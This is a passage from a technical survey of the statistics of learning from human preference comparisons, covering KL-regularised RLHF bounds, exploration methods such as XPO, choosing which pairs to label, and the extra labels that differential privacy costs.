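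A learned policy with a small gap can still earn less reward than π_η by much more than the gap. In the two-response example with η = 1, a learner that estimates the reward difference as 0.1 instead of 0.2 writes the better response 52.5% of the time instead of 55%. This lowers its expected reward by 0.0050, but its penalty is also 0.0037 lower, so its gap is only 0.0012. Halving the estimation error halves the loss in reward but divides the gap by four. An estimate of 0.3 would raise the expected reward by about 0.005 and raise the penalty by slightly more. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in reward relative to π_η to √(η · gap/2). A gap of order η/n therefore guarantees only that the loss in true reward is at most of order η/√n.

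To compare the learned policy with some other policy π′ on true reward, add the penalty back:

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ gap of π̂ + (1/η) E[KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

If π′ is the reference policy, the last term is zero, so the learned policy's true reward can fall below the reference policy's by at most the gap. This bound on how much worse the model can get therefore keeps the full 1/n rate.

If π′ is the best policy for plain reward, the last term can be large. For example, if the reference policy writes each prompt's best response 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100 = 4.6, and the last term is 0.46 when η = 10. Reducing it to 0.05 requires an η of about 92, so 1/η is about 0.011. A target gap of 0.05 is above this value and therefore falls in the slow regime. The same is true of any target g if the reference policy writes the best response less than about 37% of the time. The KL divergence is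 then greater than 1, so making the last term smaller than g also makes 1/η smaller than g. The number of comparisons is then of order 1/g² again. Liu reaches the same conclusion for multi-step problems, and this conclusion agrees with the lower bound of order 1/g² for plain reward.

A developer who uses the penalty only to get high reward therefore gains nothing in the worst case. The fast rate does reduce the number of comparisons needed by a developer who values staying close to the reference policy for its own sake, for instance to preserve skills that the comparisons don't measure. But developers usually add the penalty because they distrust the fitted reward, and the theorems above assume that the true reward belongs to the class.

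*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for learners that collect numerical rewards as they go, and its bound has an extra term for the mismatch. With a strong penalty, a small mismatch adds little to the gap. If the fitted reward is within b of the truth on every response, the gap is at most ηb²/2, which is 0.0002 for b = 0.02 and η = 1. At η = 200, a much weaker penalty, the bound rises to 0.04. This equals 2b, the largest gap that such an error can cause when there is no penalty.

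## Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who can collect new labels during training can ask people to compare responses from the current policy, or can choose specific pairs for them to compare. Both can help when the reference policy rarely produces good responses, but alternating between training and labelling is not always enough.

### When new samples repeat the old ones

Online DPO is the simplest method of this kind. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a person picks one, and the developer runs DPO again on all the comparisons so far. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that this method can stall. Their example has one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 1/2. The reference policy generates the good response with probability e^(−η/8), and the learner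 has only two candidate policies, the reference policy and the optimal one.

While every pair is the poor response twice, the labels carry no information. Both candidates fit them equally well, and DPO may return the reference policy again. With η = 100, the good response has a probability of about 1 in 268,000. It has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 134,000 rounds, and until it appears the gap can stay at about 0.37. In general, the gap can stay above 1/8 for ½e^(η/8) rounds.

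The proof assumes that DPO breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy. A learner that chose the other candidate would succeed at once, but online DPO has no rule for choosing it.

### Exploratory preference optimisation

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds such a rule. In each round the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. The learner then minimises

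DPO loss + κ Σᵢ log π(bᵢ | xᵢ),

where b₁, b₂, … are the reference policy's responses so far and κ is a small positive weight. The new term moves probability away from responses that the reference policy has already written. In the example, the DPO loss is tied after the first round, so the new term decides, and it selects the optimal policy. That policy writes the good response in the next round, and people's labels begin to carry information.

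The term works because of the Gibbs formula. If π is the optimal policy for a candidate reward r, then

log π(a | x) = log π_ref(a | x) + η[r(x, a) − V(x)],

where V(x) is the highest regularised value that any policy can reach on the prompt if r is correct. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the left side is lowest for the candidate reward that promises the largest improvement over the reference policy. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore acts on the most hopeful one. This is called optimism. If the hopeful reward is wrong, the next labels count against it. A learner with a fixed dataset never gets those labels, which is why it needs pessimism instead.

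The bound for XPO depends on the coverability coefficient,

C_cov = min over μ of the largest π(a | x)/μ(a | x),

where μ is any distribution over responses and the largest ratio is over all policies in the class and all prompts and responses. Coverage depends on the reference policy, but coverability depends only on the policy class. For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the most that any policy in the class gives it, so C_cov is the sum of these maximum probabilities. In the example it is just under 2, although the optimal policy has a coverage of about 268,000. A thousand policies that each always write a different answer have a coverability of 1,000. If all of them spread their probability over much the same answers, it is close to 1.

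Xie and colleagues prove that after n rounds the best policy XPO has produced has a gap of at most order

√(C_cov log N/n)

for N candidate policies, up to logarithms and a factor that grows as e^(2R) when rewards range up to R. The class must contain the optimal policy. The bound has no factor of e^η, so the developer can weaken the penalty as n grows and obtain a 1/√n guarantee for plain reward as well.

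The bound for χPO on a fixed dataset has the same form, with the coverage of the comparison policy in place of C_cov. Either quantity can be smaller. If a class contains 1,000 policies that each always give a different answer, its coverability is 1,000, but if the reference policy gives the best answer 10% of the time, the coverage of the best policy is only 10. Exploration has the better guarantee mainly when the reference policy is poor.

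XPO needs only a one-line change to online DPO, but its objective is generally not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimise as the penalty weakens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model supplying the labels. XPO scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the new term, but they warn that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. They also sampled both responses from the current policy, although they warn that this can prevent adequate exploration when the penalty is weak.

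### Total loss during learning

If users see the responses while the learner is still training, the gap in every round matters, so we measure regret, the sum of the gaps over all n rounds. For a single prompt with A possible responses and no KL penalty, the gap in round t is of order √(A/t), and regret is of order √(An). Under the KL-regularised objective, the gap is quadratic in the reward error and can fall as ηA/t, so regret can grow as slowly as ηA log n.

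Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved nearly matching bounds for this case in March 2026. Their learner sees numerical rewards. It adds a bonus to each response's average reward, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times it has tried that response, and then applies the Gibbs formula. Its regret is

- at most order ηA log² n when η is below √(n/A), where no learner can do better than order ηA log n
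- of order √(An) when η is larger, up to logarithms, and no learner can do better than √(An).

Ignoring constants, with A = 10, η = 1 and a million rounds, ηA log n is 138, ηA log² n is about 1,900 and √(An) is about 3,200. The extra logarithm therefore removes much of the advantage over √(An) at this sample size. An earlier bound for general reward classes gives ηA² log² n for this problem, which is ten times larger than ηA log² n.

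### Greedy sampling

A strong penalty can make the bonus unnecessary, just as it can make pessimism unnecessary with a fixed dataset. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy. A response that the reference policy sometimes generates therefore keeps appearing, even if the learner badly underestimates its reward.

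Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use this to analyse a learner that fits the labels by maximum likelihood and samples from the resulting optimal policy without any bonus. As in XPO, the other response comes from the reference policy. The regret is at most of order

e^η d_E log(Nn),

where N is the number of candidate preference models and d_E is their eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often a new pair can surprise the learner, in the sense that candidates which agreed on the earlier pairs disagree about this one. For linear rewards it is about d, up to logarithms. The theorem also covers preferences that form cycles, where the goal is a KL-regularised version of the von Neumann winner, and Wu and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret under the Bradley-Terry model too.

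The result is consistent with the example in which online DPO stalls, because the stall lasts for a number of rounds exponential in η and the greedy bound also has a factor exponential in η. That factor is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. Standard implementations set the penalty weight 1/η between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts η between 10 and 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can't learn much about those implementations from the guarantee.

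In September 2026, Wang and colleagues gave a bound for a greedy learner that does not depend on the eluder dimension, d_E. For numerical rewards the bound is of order ηe^(2η) log n log(Nn), and they extend the approach to comparisons. The bound for a learner with an optimistic bonus has roughly d_E in place of e^(2η), so the greedy bound is smaller when η is below ½ log d_E, or about 4.2 for an eluder dimension of 4,096.

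### How on-policy training improves its own data

These theorems don't explain why ordinary on-policy training, which has no bonus, often works well with weak penalties. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, offers an explanation for policies of the form

π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) exp(w · φ(x, a)),

where w is η times the reward weights. It measures coverage through features. One policy covers another well if its responses vary at least as much in every feature direction, up to a factor C.

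The lower bound concerns learners that see only pairs from the reference policy. In the hard problems, the optimal policy is nearly uniform over d responses, but the reference policy almost always produces the same one, so the learner must learn about many rare responses from the few pairs that contain them. Once n is large enough, every such learner's expected KL divergence from the optimal policy is at least of order C/n on some problem. The coverage factor C can be as large as about e^ρ, where ρ is the largest allowed sum of the absolute values of the weights w. With fixed data, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows with C at every level of accuracy.

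In the on-policy method, the current policy writes both responses in a new batch of m comparisons, and the developer runs DPO on that batch. If the current weights are within a distance r of the optimal ones, the squared error after the update is at most about

c · C(r)/m,

where C(r) is the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within that distance, and c collects the other factors. C(r) is at most e^(2r) and falls to 1 as r shrinks, so a more accurate policy also produces more informative comparisons.

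Suppose that c = 1, C(r) = e^(2r), the initial distance is 3 and each batch has 1,000 comparisons.

| Round | Coverage factor at the start | Error bound at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

By the same formula, 3,000 comparisons from the reference policy would give an error of 0.37, and reaching an error of 0.034 would take about 358,000. Further on-policy rounds of the same size barely reduce the error, because coverage is already almost perfect and the remaining error comes from the noise in 1,000 labels.

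The paper calls this an exponential separation, which applies only to the extra comparisons needed when coverage is poor. Reducing the error in w to e still takes on the order of 1/e² comparisons. For bounded rewards and a target g for the KL-regularised gap, the total is of order η/g + C, ignoring logarithms and factors of d. Coverage therefore adds a term to the total rather than multiplying it, as in Zhao and colleagues' two-round method.

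The first batch must still be large enough to overcome the reference policy's poor coverage, and C can be exponential in η. If coverage worsens quickly with distance, the developer can start with a large batch, shrink the next few, and finish with another large one, so the total is roughly the first batch plus the last. The theorem also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary in every feature direction, and its bound grows faster with d than the lower bound does, by a factor of about d.

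The paper's experiments agree with the theory but don't isolate the effect of fresh samples. On a chat task with Llama 3, on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4% over three rounds. Ordinary DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset. The on-policy runs received new labels in every round, so they used about three times as many as ordinary DPO, and a reward model supplied all of them.

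The choice of reference policy for the penalty also matters. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward directly, penalises distance from the previous round's policy. Even with a perfect solution in every round, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref exp(kηr), so the penalty weakens each round and the policy eventually produces only its highest-reward response. In the experiments, REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%.

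### Designing the pairs in advance

Optimal design chooses inputs so that the least certain prediction is as accurate as possible. For linear models, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem guarantees a distribution over inputs that keeps the variance of every prediction at or below d/n times the variance of the label noise. Comparisons complicate this because they only give information about differences between responses to the same prompt. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* constructs a version of this design for comparisons, with d² in place of d in the bound.

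In each round, the learner takes half of its comparisons from this design and half from the current policy. The designed half makes the first estimate accurate enough everywhere that the first updated policy covers the optimal one well. The on-policy comparisons in the second round then measure the rewards that matter. Two rounds are enough, and for bounded rewards they require on the order of ηd/g comparisons, with no coverage factor.

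However, the guarantee applies only when the error in w is at most about 1/d, which takes on the order of d³ comparisons even when η = 1. For d = 4,096, that is about 69 billion comparisons, ignoring constants. The learner also has to compute a separate design for each prompt over all possible responses, which is feasible for a short menu of responses but not for free text.

### What no choice of pairs can improve

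In the hypercube example with poor coverage, at most a fraction 2/C of the reference policy's records compare a prompt's two responses. A learner that chooses the pairs can compare them in every record, so it needs fewer records by a factor of at least C/2, or 50 when C = 100. But the lower bound of 0.13√(d/n) was derived assuming that every record compares the two responses, so it still holds when the learner chooses the pairs.

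The lower bound of Roy and colleagues, which also allows any rule for choosing pairs, extends this to general policy classes. It is of order √(d_N/n), where d_N is the class's Natarajan dimension. This dimension is the largest m for which we can find m prompts, and two different choices for each, such that every one of the 2^m ways of picking between them matches some policy in the class. It is 1 for a class in which each policy makes the same choice on every prompt, and at least 50 for a class that can treat 50 prompts independently.

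The paper's own method attains this order up to logarithmic factors. It first compares random pairs, then picks each pair with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated win rate. It is therefore 2.8 times as likely to pick an evenly matched pair as one with a 90% win rate. The upper bound requires the estimated win rates to converge faster than n^(−1/4), which flexible models such as neural networks can achieve under suitable conditions.

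Any improvement over random pairs must therefore come from smaller constants, which the theory doesn't guarantee. If every pair has the same influence on the estimated scores, the leading variance in the bound is the same as for random pairs. Weights proportional to √(p(1 − p)) would reduce it. The method still did better than random pairs in simulations with 1,000 comparisons among three or five models. The gain was largest when a separate regression estimated each pair's win rate, and often modest when a single Bradley-Terry model estimated them all. With the Bradley-Terry model, three other rules for choosing informative pairs sometimes did worse than random choice.

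## What differential privacy promises and what the noise costs

Choosing informative pairs reduces the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, but protecting the people behind the data increases it, because the protection adds random noise. The size of the increase depends on what the noise protects and who adds it.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data, such as one person's label, can change what a method releases. Suppose the datasets T and T′ differ in only one unit. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outputs,

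P(M(T) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε P(M(T′) ∈ O) + δ.

Leaving δ aside, changing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 55 for ε = 4. T and T′ can swap places in the formula, so the same factor limits how far a probability can fall.

The guarantee also limits how well an observer can infer which response a person preferred. Suppose the observer initially thinks either preference is equally likely, then sees the output of a method with δ = 0. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, calculate that the observer's best guess is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 47.5% for ε = 0.1, 26.9% for ε = 1 and 1.8% for ε = 4.

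The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn without the person's data. If 90% of people prefer short answers, anyone who knows this can guess a stranger's preference with 90% accuracy, however much noise is added to that stranger's label.

Cho and Sun describe δ as the probability of a rare failure in which the ε bound may not hold. A useful δ is far below 1/n, because at δ = 1/n a company could publish one of its n records in full, chosen at random, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Any given record has only a 1/n chance of being published.

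Privacy budgets add up when a company reuses the same data. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons, each with ε = 1, have a combined budget of 2 under the simplest accounting rule. If the company trains them on comparisons from separate sets of people, the combined budget stays at 1.

### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

Under local privacy, each annotator's own device randomises the data before sending it. Under central privacy, a trusted holder keeps the raw data and randomises only what it releases, so annotators are not protected if someone steals the raw data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) add in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that some annotators may be unwilling or legally unable to share raw feedback. A locally private method is also centrally private with the same budget, but the reverse is not true.

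The second choice is whether T and T′ may differ in one label, one whole record with its prompt and responses, or everything one user contributed. Chowdhury and colleagues protect only the label, because they assume that the prompts come from a public dataset and that only the annotator's opinion is sensitive.

An annotator's choice between two answers about abortion law hints at the annotator's politics. Label privacy keeps an employer who studies the trained model from being confident about which answer the annotator chose. It does not cover the Parkinson's patient in Cho and Sun's example, but record privacy does. The patient's prompt also mentions the San Francisco Bay Area, a diagnosis two years ago, a current drug and a fear of impulse-control problems, and these details together could identify one person. If the tuned model repeats the prompt, the patient is exposed even under label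 privacy with ε = 0, where every label is a coin flip, because the text went into training unchanged.

User privacy matters when one person supplies many records. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) uses a bound for this case, in which t records can change at once and the factor e^ε becomes e^(tε). For someone with 20 comparisons and a record budget of ε = 1, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. Under this bound, a user budget of 1 would require a record budget of 0.05.

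Any unit can in principle go with either kind of noise, but local privacy for whole records needs far more data. Any two conversations must produce nearly the same distribution of reports, so the reports can preserve little of the text. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) shows that for many problems with d-dimensional data, n locally private records are only about as informative as ε²n/d ordinary ones. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, a million records would be about as informative as 61 ordinary ones, ignoring constants. Researchers working on preference data therefore mostly use local noise for labels and central noise for whole records.

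### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for survey questions that people avoid answering honestly. Each person reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, someone who prefers A reports A 73.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B reports A 26.9% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is e^1, as the definition requires, and δ is zero.

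The learner can correct for the flips on average. If 550 of 1,000 people prefer A, A's true lead is 100, but its expected lead in the reports is only 46. Multiplying by the privacy factor

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1, brings the expected lead back to 100. It also multiplies the random variation by 2.16, so the correction doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

No local mechanism can preserve more information about a single binary label than randomised response. Weng and colleagues cite a result that any ε-locally private report on such a label is equivalent to randomised response followed by further random processing. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026) report in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* that allowing a positive δ does not improve accuracy in the local model, though it can in the central one.

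### Noise in the training

A trusted holder can use much less noise, because it adds noise to a result that already combines many people's data. One way is objective perturbation, which Chowdhury and colleagues use for central label privacy. The holder draws a random vector b and minimises

nℓ(θ) + b · θ,

where ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood, usually with a small quadratic term to ensure that there is a single minimum. At the minimum, the gradient of everything except b · θ equals −b. Changing one label changes that gradient by one feature difference, whose length is at most 2L if no feature vector is longer than L. The same released weights could therefore have come from either dataset, with noise vectors at most 2L apart. If b varies over a much wider range than 2L, the two explanations are almost equally probable, and an observer can't tell which label was the real one.

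This argument requires the holder to find the exact minimum, which is realistic for a linear reward but not for a whole neural network. The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each step, the holder does the following.

1. It picks a random batch of records and computes the gradient of the loss for each one.
2. It shortens every gradient longer than a limit G to length G, which is called clipping.
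3. It averages the gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to G.
4. It moves the weights against the noisy average.

With a batch of 500 records and G = 1, replacing one record can move the average gradient by at most 2/500 = 0.004, so the noise only has to hide a shift of that size. A gradient depends on the prompt and both responses as well as the label, so DP-SGD protects the whole record. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and software tracks the total. The noise has a component for every weight, so its length grows as √d. At d = 4,096, it is 64 times as long as the noise in a single weight.

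Clipping can distort training, because the average of the shortened gradients may point in a different direction from the true average. Cho and Sun note that the holder can avoid this for a linear reward by setting G to 2L, since no gradient is longer than that. DPO's gradients have no such limit, because they contain the gradient of log π(a | x), which can become arbitrarily large when the policy gives a response very little probability.

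### Policies at no further cost

If a reward model is private, anything the developer calculates from it without returning to the data is also private. This property is called post-processing. It holds because a final result falls in a set O exactly when the reward model falls in the set of models that lead to O, and the definition of privacy already covers that set. The guarantee still holds if the calculation involves random choices, provided that they don't depend on the data.

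Cho and Sun use this property to show that an RLHF pipeline is as private as its reward-learning step. A developer could train ten policies from one private reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and publish them all without using any more of the privacy budget. A pipeline that adds noise both when it learns the reward and when it trains the policy on the same data has to split the budget between the two stages, for example by dividing a total of ε = 1 into 0.5 for each.

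However, any further use of the protected data needs its own noise, including checking the ten policies against the raw labels to choose the best one. Under record privacy, the prompts used to train the policy must also come from outside the protected data.

With randomised response the rule is simpler. The learner never has the true labels, so all of its training is post-processing.

### Why local noise multiplies the sample size

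In the earlier example with two responses, people prefer the better one with probability 1/2 + D, where D = 0.05. If each person uses randomised response with ε = 1, the probability that a report favours the better response is

0.55 × 0.731 + 0.45 × 0.269 = 0.5231.

Randomisation shrinks the margin from D = 0.05 to D/c(1) = 0.0231, and the learner otherwise faces the same problem as before. For an error of 10%, the lower bound rises from 46 labels to 215, and the number sufficient for the majority vote by Hoeffding's inequality rises from 461 to 2,157. Both grow by a factor of c(1)², about 4.7, because the number of labels is proportional to 1/D². Wu and colleagues describe the same loss as a smaller effective sample, n/c(ε)², so 10,000 randomised labels at ε = 1 give as much information as about 2,140 true ones.

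A more general argument covers every local mechanism and every kind of data. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of one person's raw data under two hypotheses, and Q₁ and Q₂ the distributions of the private report. Duchi and colleagues proved that

KL(Q₁ ‖ Q₂) + KL(Q₂ ‖ Q₁) ≤ min(4, e^(2ε)) (e^ε − 1)² TV(P₁, P₂)².

For small ε, the right-hand side is about ε² TV², so privacy makes any two hypotheses harder to tell apart. The bound is finite even when the KL divergence between the raw distributions is infinite, which happens when some observation is possible under only one hypothesis. The bound also adds up over people, even when each person's randomisation depends on earlier reports, so a learner can't avoid this added difficulty by adapting its questions.

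In the example, the total variation distance for one raw label is 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the inequality limits the sum of the two divergences to 0.000135, close to the 0.000100 that randomised response achieves. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.118, which is useless because it exceeds 0.040, the sum for the raw labels.

A sharper result covers larger privacy budgets. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give a short proof of a theorem by Asoodeh and Zhang that every ε-local mechanism divides the KL divergence by at least c(ε)², and that no larger factor holds in general. At ε = 1, the KL divergence per label falls from 0.0201 to at most 0.0043, so a learner needs at least 214 labels whatever local mechanism people use. The lower bound for randomised response was 215, so a cleverer design could gain almost nothing. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local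 Differential Privacy* (2026) lists this result and a similar one, that total variation shrinks by a factor of at least c(ε).

Local privacy can increase the number of people needed by more than a constant factor when the data have no upper limit. Duchi and colleagues studied the mean of a quantity with bounded variance that can occasionally be enormous. Without privacy, the mean squared error falls as 1/n. With local privacy, it can fall no faster than 1/√(ε²n). At ε = 1, an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 people instead of 100, ignoring constants. Preference labels avoid this problem because they have only two possible values.

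### Why central noise adds to it

Now suppose a trusted holder counts the raw votes. Changing one label changes A's lead over B by 2. The holder draws a single random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε, adds it to the lead, and announces which response is then ahead. Shifting this distribution by 2 changes its density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, so the announcement is ε-differentially private.

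The expected lead is 2Dn and the added noise is of order 1/ε, so the lead exceeds the noise once n is of order 1/(εD). The lead must also exceed the ordinary variation among voters, which takes about 1/D² labels, as before. With local noise and a small ε, the expected lead in the reports is about εDn, while the variation among n reports is still about √n, so the learner needs on the order of 1/(ε²D²) labels.

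Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, show that the central requirement of order

1/D² + 1/(εD)

is the best possible up to constants. They also show that privacy costs at most a constant factor once ε exceeds the largest log-ratio between the probabilities of a label under the two hypotheses. Here that is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

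The second term comes from a private version of Le Cam's method, which Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2020) present in *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*. It depends on how many records someone would have to change to make data from one hypothesis look like data from the other. In the example, changing one label in ten on average turns votes that favour A 55% of the time into votes that favour A 45% of the time. If k is the expected number of changes, privacy limits how differently the method can behave on the two datasets, and for δ = 0 the larger error probability is at least

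0.45e^(−10εk).

With k = 2Dn, this stays above 10% until n reaches 0.075/(εD). For this reason alone, the method needs at least 151 labels at ε = 0.01. The true requirement is probably much higher, because the noisy vote needs about 3,300. Both numbers grow as 1/ε when ε is small.

The same pattern holds for estimating the win rate itself. *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints* (2022) gives lower bounds on the squared error of order 1/n without privacy and 1/(εn)² with central privacy. The privacy bound is larger only when ε is below about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 people.

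The table compares the two kinds of noise for D = 0.05 and an error of 10%. The last two columns show approximately how many labels the majority vote needs, compared with about 163 without privacy.

| ε | True label reported | c(ε)² | Labels with local noise | Labels with central noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 | 65,800 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.7 | 2,740 | 190 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.68 | 770 | 170 |
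| 2 | 88.1% | 1.72 | 280 | 165 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.08 | 175 | 163 |

The difference between central and local noise grows as the problem gets harder. With D = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, the vote needs about 16,400 labels without privacy and 17,200 with central noise, an increase of 5%. With local noise it needs about 6.6 million, because the factor of 401 applies at every D.

Local noise requires few extra labels only when it protects very little. At ε = 4, it raises the number of labels needed by 8%, but more than 98% of the reports are true. Grosse and colleagues say that many real systems use large privacy budgets, probably because small ones reduce accuracy, and that the resulting protection is weak and hard to interpret. They propose a different measure of leakage, which assumes that no value of the private data is too rare. Under this assumption, some procedures need no extra data, but the guarantee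 no longer holds for every distribution of the data.

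## Learning when every label may have been flipped

When annotators use randomised response, the learner knows how often labels are flipped but not which ones. In the example with two responses, this multiplied the number of labels needed by c(ε)². The same factor appears in the bounds for rewards and policies, although the actual increase can be much larger for pairs in which annotators strongly prefer one response.

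### A lower bound for private rewards

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if each label passes through an ε-private mechanism, every estimate of a linear reward has an expected squared error of at least order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)² n)

on some problem, once n is large enough. The error is the one in predicted reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs. The first term is the limit without privacy. The second comes from combining Fano's method with the inequality of Duchi and colleagues, which caps the information in a private report. It is 90 times the first term at ε = 0.1, about a third of it at ε = 1, and negligible at ε = 4. For the error in the weights themselves, both terms grow by a factor of d/L², where L is the largest length of a feature vector.

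This expression has the same order as c(ε)²d/n for every ε. Let u = 1/(e^ε − 1). Then c(ε) = 1 + 2u, and (1 + 2u)² lies between 1 + u² and 5(1 + u²). A method with a squared error of order c(ε)²d/n is therefore minimax optimal up to constants, as long as the range of rewards stays fixed.

### Where the first analysis of maximum likelihood stopped

The obvious method is maximum likelihood with the flips built into the model. Let q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) be the probability of a true report, and let p = σ(t) be the probability that a person prefers the first response when the reward difference is t. A report then favours the first response with probability

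p̃ = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p,

and the learner picks the reward that makes the reports most probable.

Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the error of this method only when ε > 2LB, where B is the largest length of the weight vector. As in the non-private proof, they needed the loss to curve upwards everywhere. With flipped labels, the curvature is

- σ′(t) − σ′(t + ε) for a report that favours the first response
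- σ′(t) − σ′(t − ε) for a report that favours the second.

Both are positive only when |t| < ε/2, because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. At ε = 1, this covers pairs with win rates between 38% and 62%. Outside that range, the loss for a surprising report levels off, since a flip could always explain the report. At ε = 1, the loss never exceeds −ln(1 − q) = 1.31, however confident the prediction.

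The stated threshold of 2LB works for reward differences of up to LB. But two feature vectors of length L can produce a difference of 2LB, and the same calculation then requires ε > 4LB. With LB = 1, the two thresholds are ε = 2 and ε = 4, at which 88% and 98% of reports are true, so the analysis leaves out the smaller values of ε that give the strongest privacy.

### A loss that cancels the flips

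To cover every ε, Chowdhury and colleagues changed the loss. Let ℓ(A) = −log p be the ordinary loss when a person prefers A, and ℓ(B) = −log(1 − p) the loss when the person prefers B. For a report that favours A, the new loss is

q ℓ(A) − (1 − q) ℓ(B),

and for a report that favours B the two letters swap places. Averaged over the random flip, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label divided by c(ε).

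Suppose the model predicts that A wins 80% of the time, and ε = 1. The new loss is −0.27 for a report of A and 1.12 for a report of B. If the person prefers A, the report is A 73.1% of the time, so the new loss averages 0.103. The ordinary loss would be 0.223, 2.16 times as large.

The curvature of the new loss is σ′(t)/c(ε) for either report. This is positive at every t and every ε, so the earlier proof works again with a curvature that is smaller by c(ε). The squared error is at most of order

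c(ε)²d/(γ²n),

where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, as before. The bound matches the lower bound except for γ. For d = 4,096, LB = 1 and a typical error of 0.1 in reward differences, the number of comparisons that is enough rises from 37 million without privacy to about 174 million at ε = 1 and 620 million at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants.

Chowdhury and colleagues also give a version that goes through the comparisons once, adjusting the weights after each, instead of finding the exact minimum. Its error in the weights still falls as c(ε)/√n, up to a factor that grows as √(log log n). This version requires feature differences that vary in every direction. The approach also extends to the Thurstone model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian.

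### Maximum likelihood is near-optimal after all

Weng and colleagues later showed that the restriction on ε came from the proof, not the method. Their argument does not use curvature and has two steps.

The first step is to apply the standard theory of maximum likelihood to the reports instead of the true labels. If one of N candidate models gives the true preference probabilities, then the same model with the flips added gives the true report probabilities, so the theory applies unchanged. The mean squared error in the predicted report probability p̃ is at most of order (log N)/n.

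Second, they convert this into an error in p. Randomised response shrinks every difference in win probability by a factor of c(ε), so undoing it gives a mean squared error of at most order

c(ε)² log N/n.

For a linear reward, this is c(ε)²d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by the slope of the sigmoid turns the error in win probabilities into an error in rewards.

The new loss of Chowdhury and colleagues still has the advantage of being convex for linear rewards, so standard methods find its minimum. The theorem of Weng and colleagues is about the reward with the highest likelihood, which may be harder to find because the likelihood of flipped labels can have several local peaks.

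For a single pair, the two methods usually give the same answer. If 60% of reports favour A at ε = 1, both estimate that people prefer A 71.6% of the time. Across pairs, the new loss at its minimum weights every pair's prediction error equally, while maximum likelihood weights each error in proportion to σ′(t)/(p̃(1 − p̃)). At ε = 1, maximum likelihood gives a pair with a reward difference of 3 about a fifth of the weight of an evenly matched pair. By standard large-sample theory, maximum likelihood's weights give the smallest variance, so it should be slightly more accurate when its global maximum is easy to find.

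### Lopsided pairs lose the most

The factor c(ε)² is exact only for evenly matched responses. For other pairs, comparing the information in a report with the information in a true label shows that privacy multiplies the number of labels by

c(ε)² × p̃(1 − p̃)/(p(1 − p)).

At ε = 1, this is 4.7 for an evenly matched pair, and 5.7, 21 and 53 for reward differences of 1, 3 and 4. When people prefer one response 98% of the time, the true labels hardly vary, so a few exceptions are informative. After randomisation, 28% of the reported labels favour the worse response, and nearly all of those are flips.

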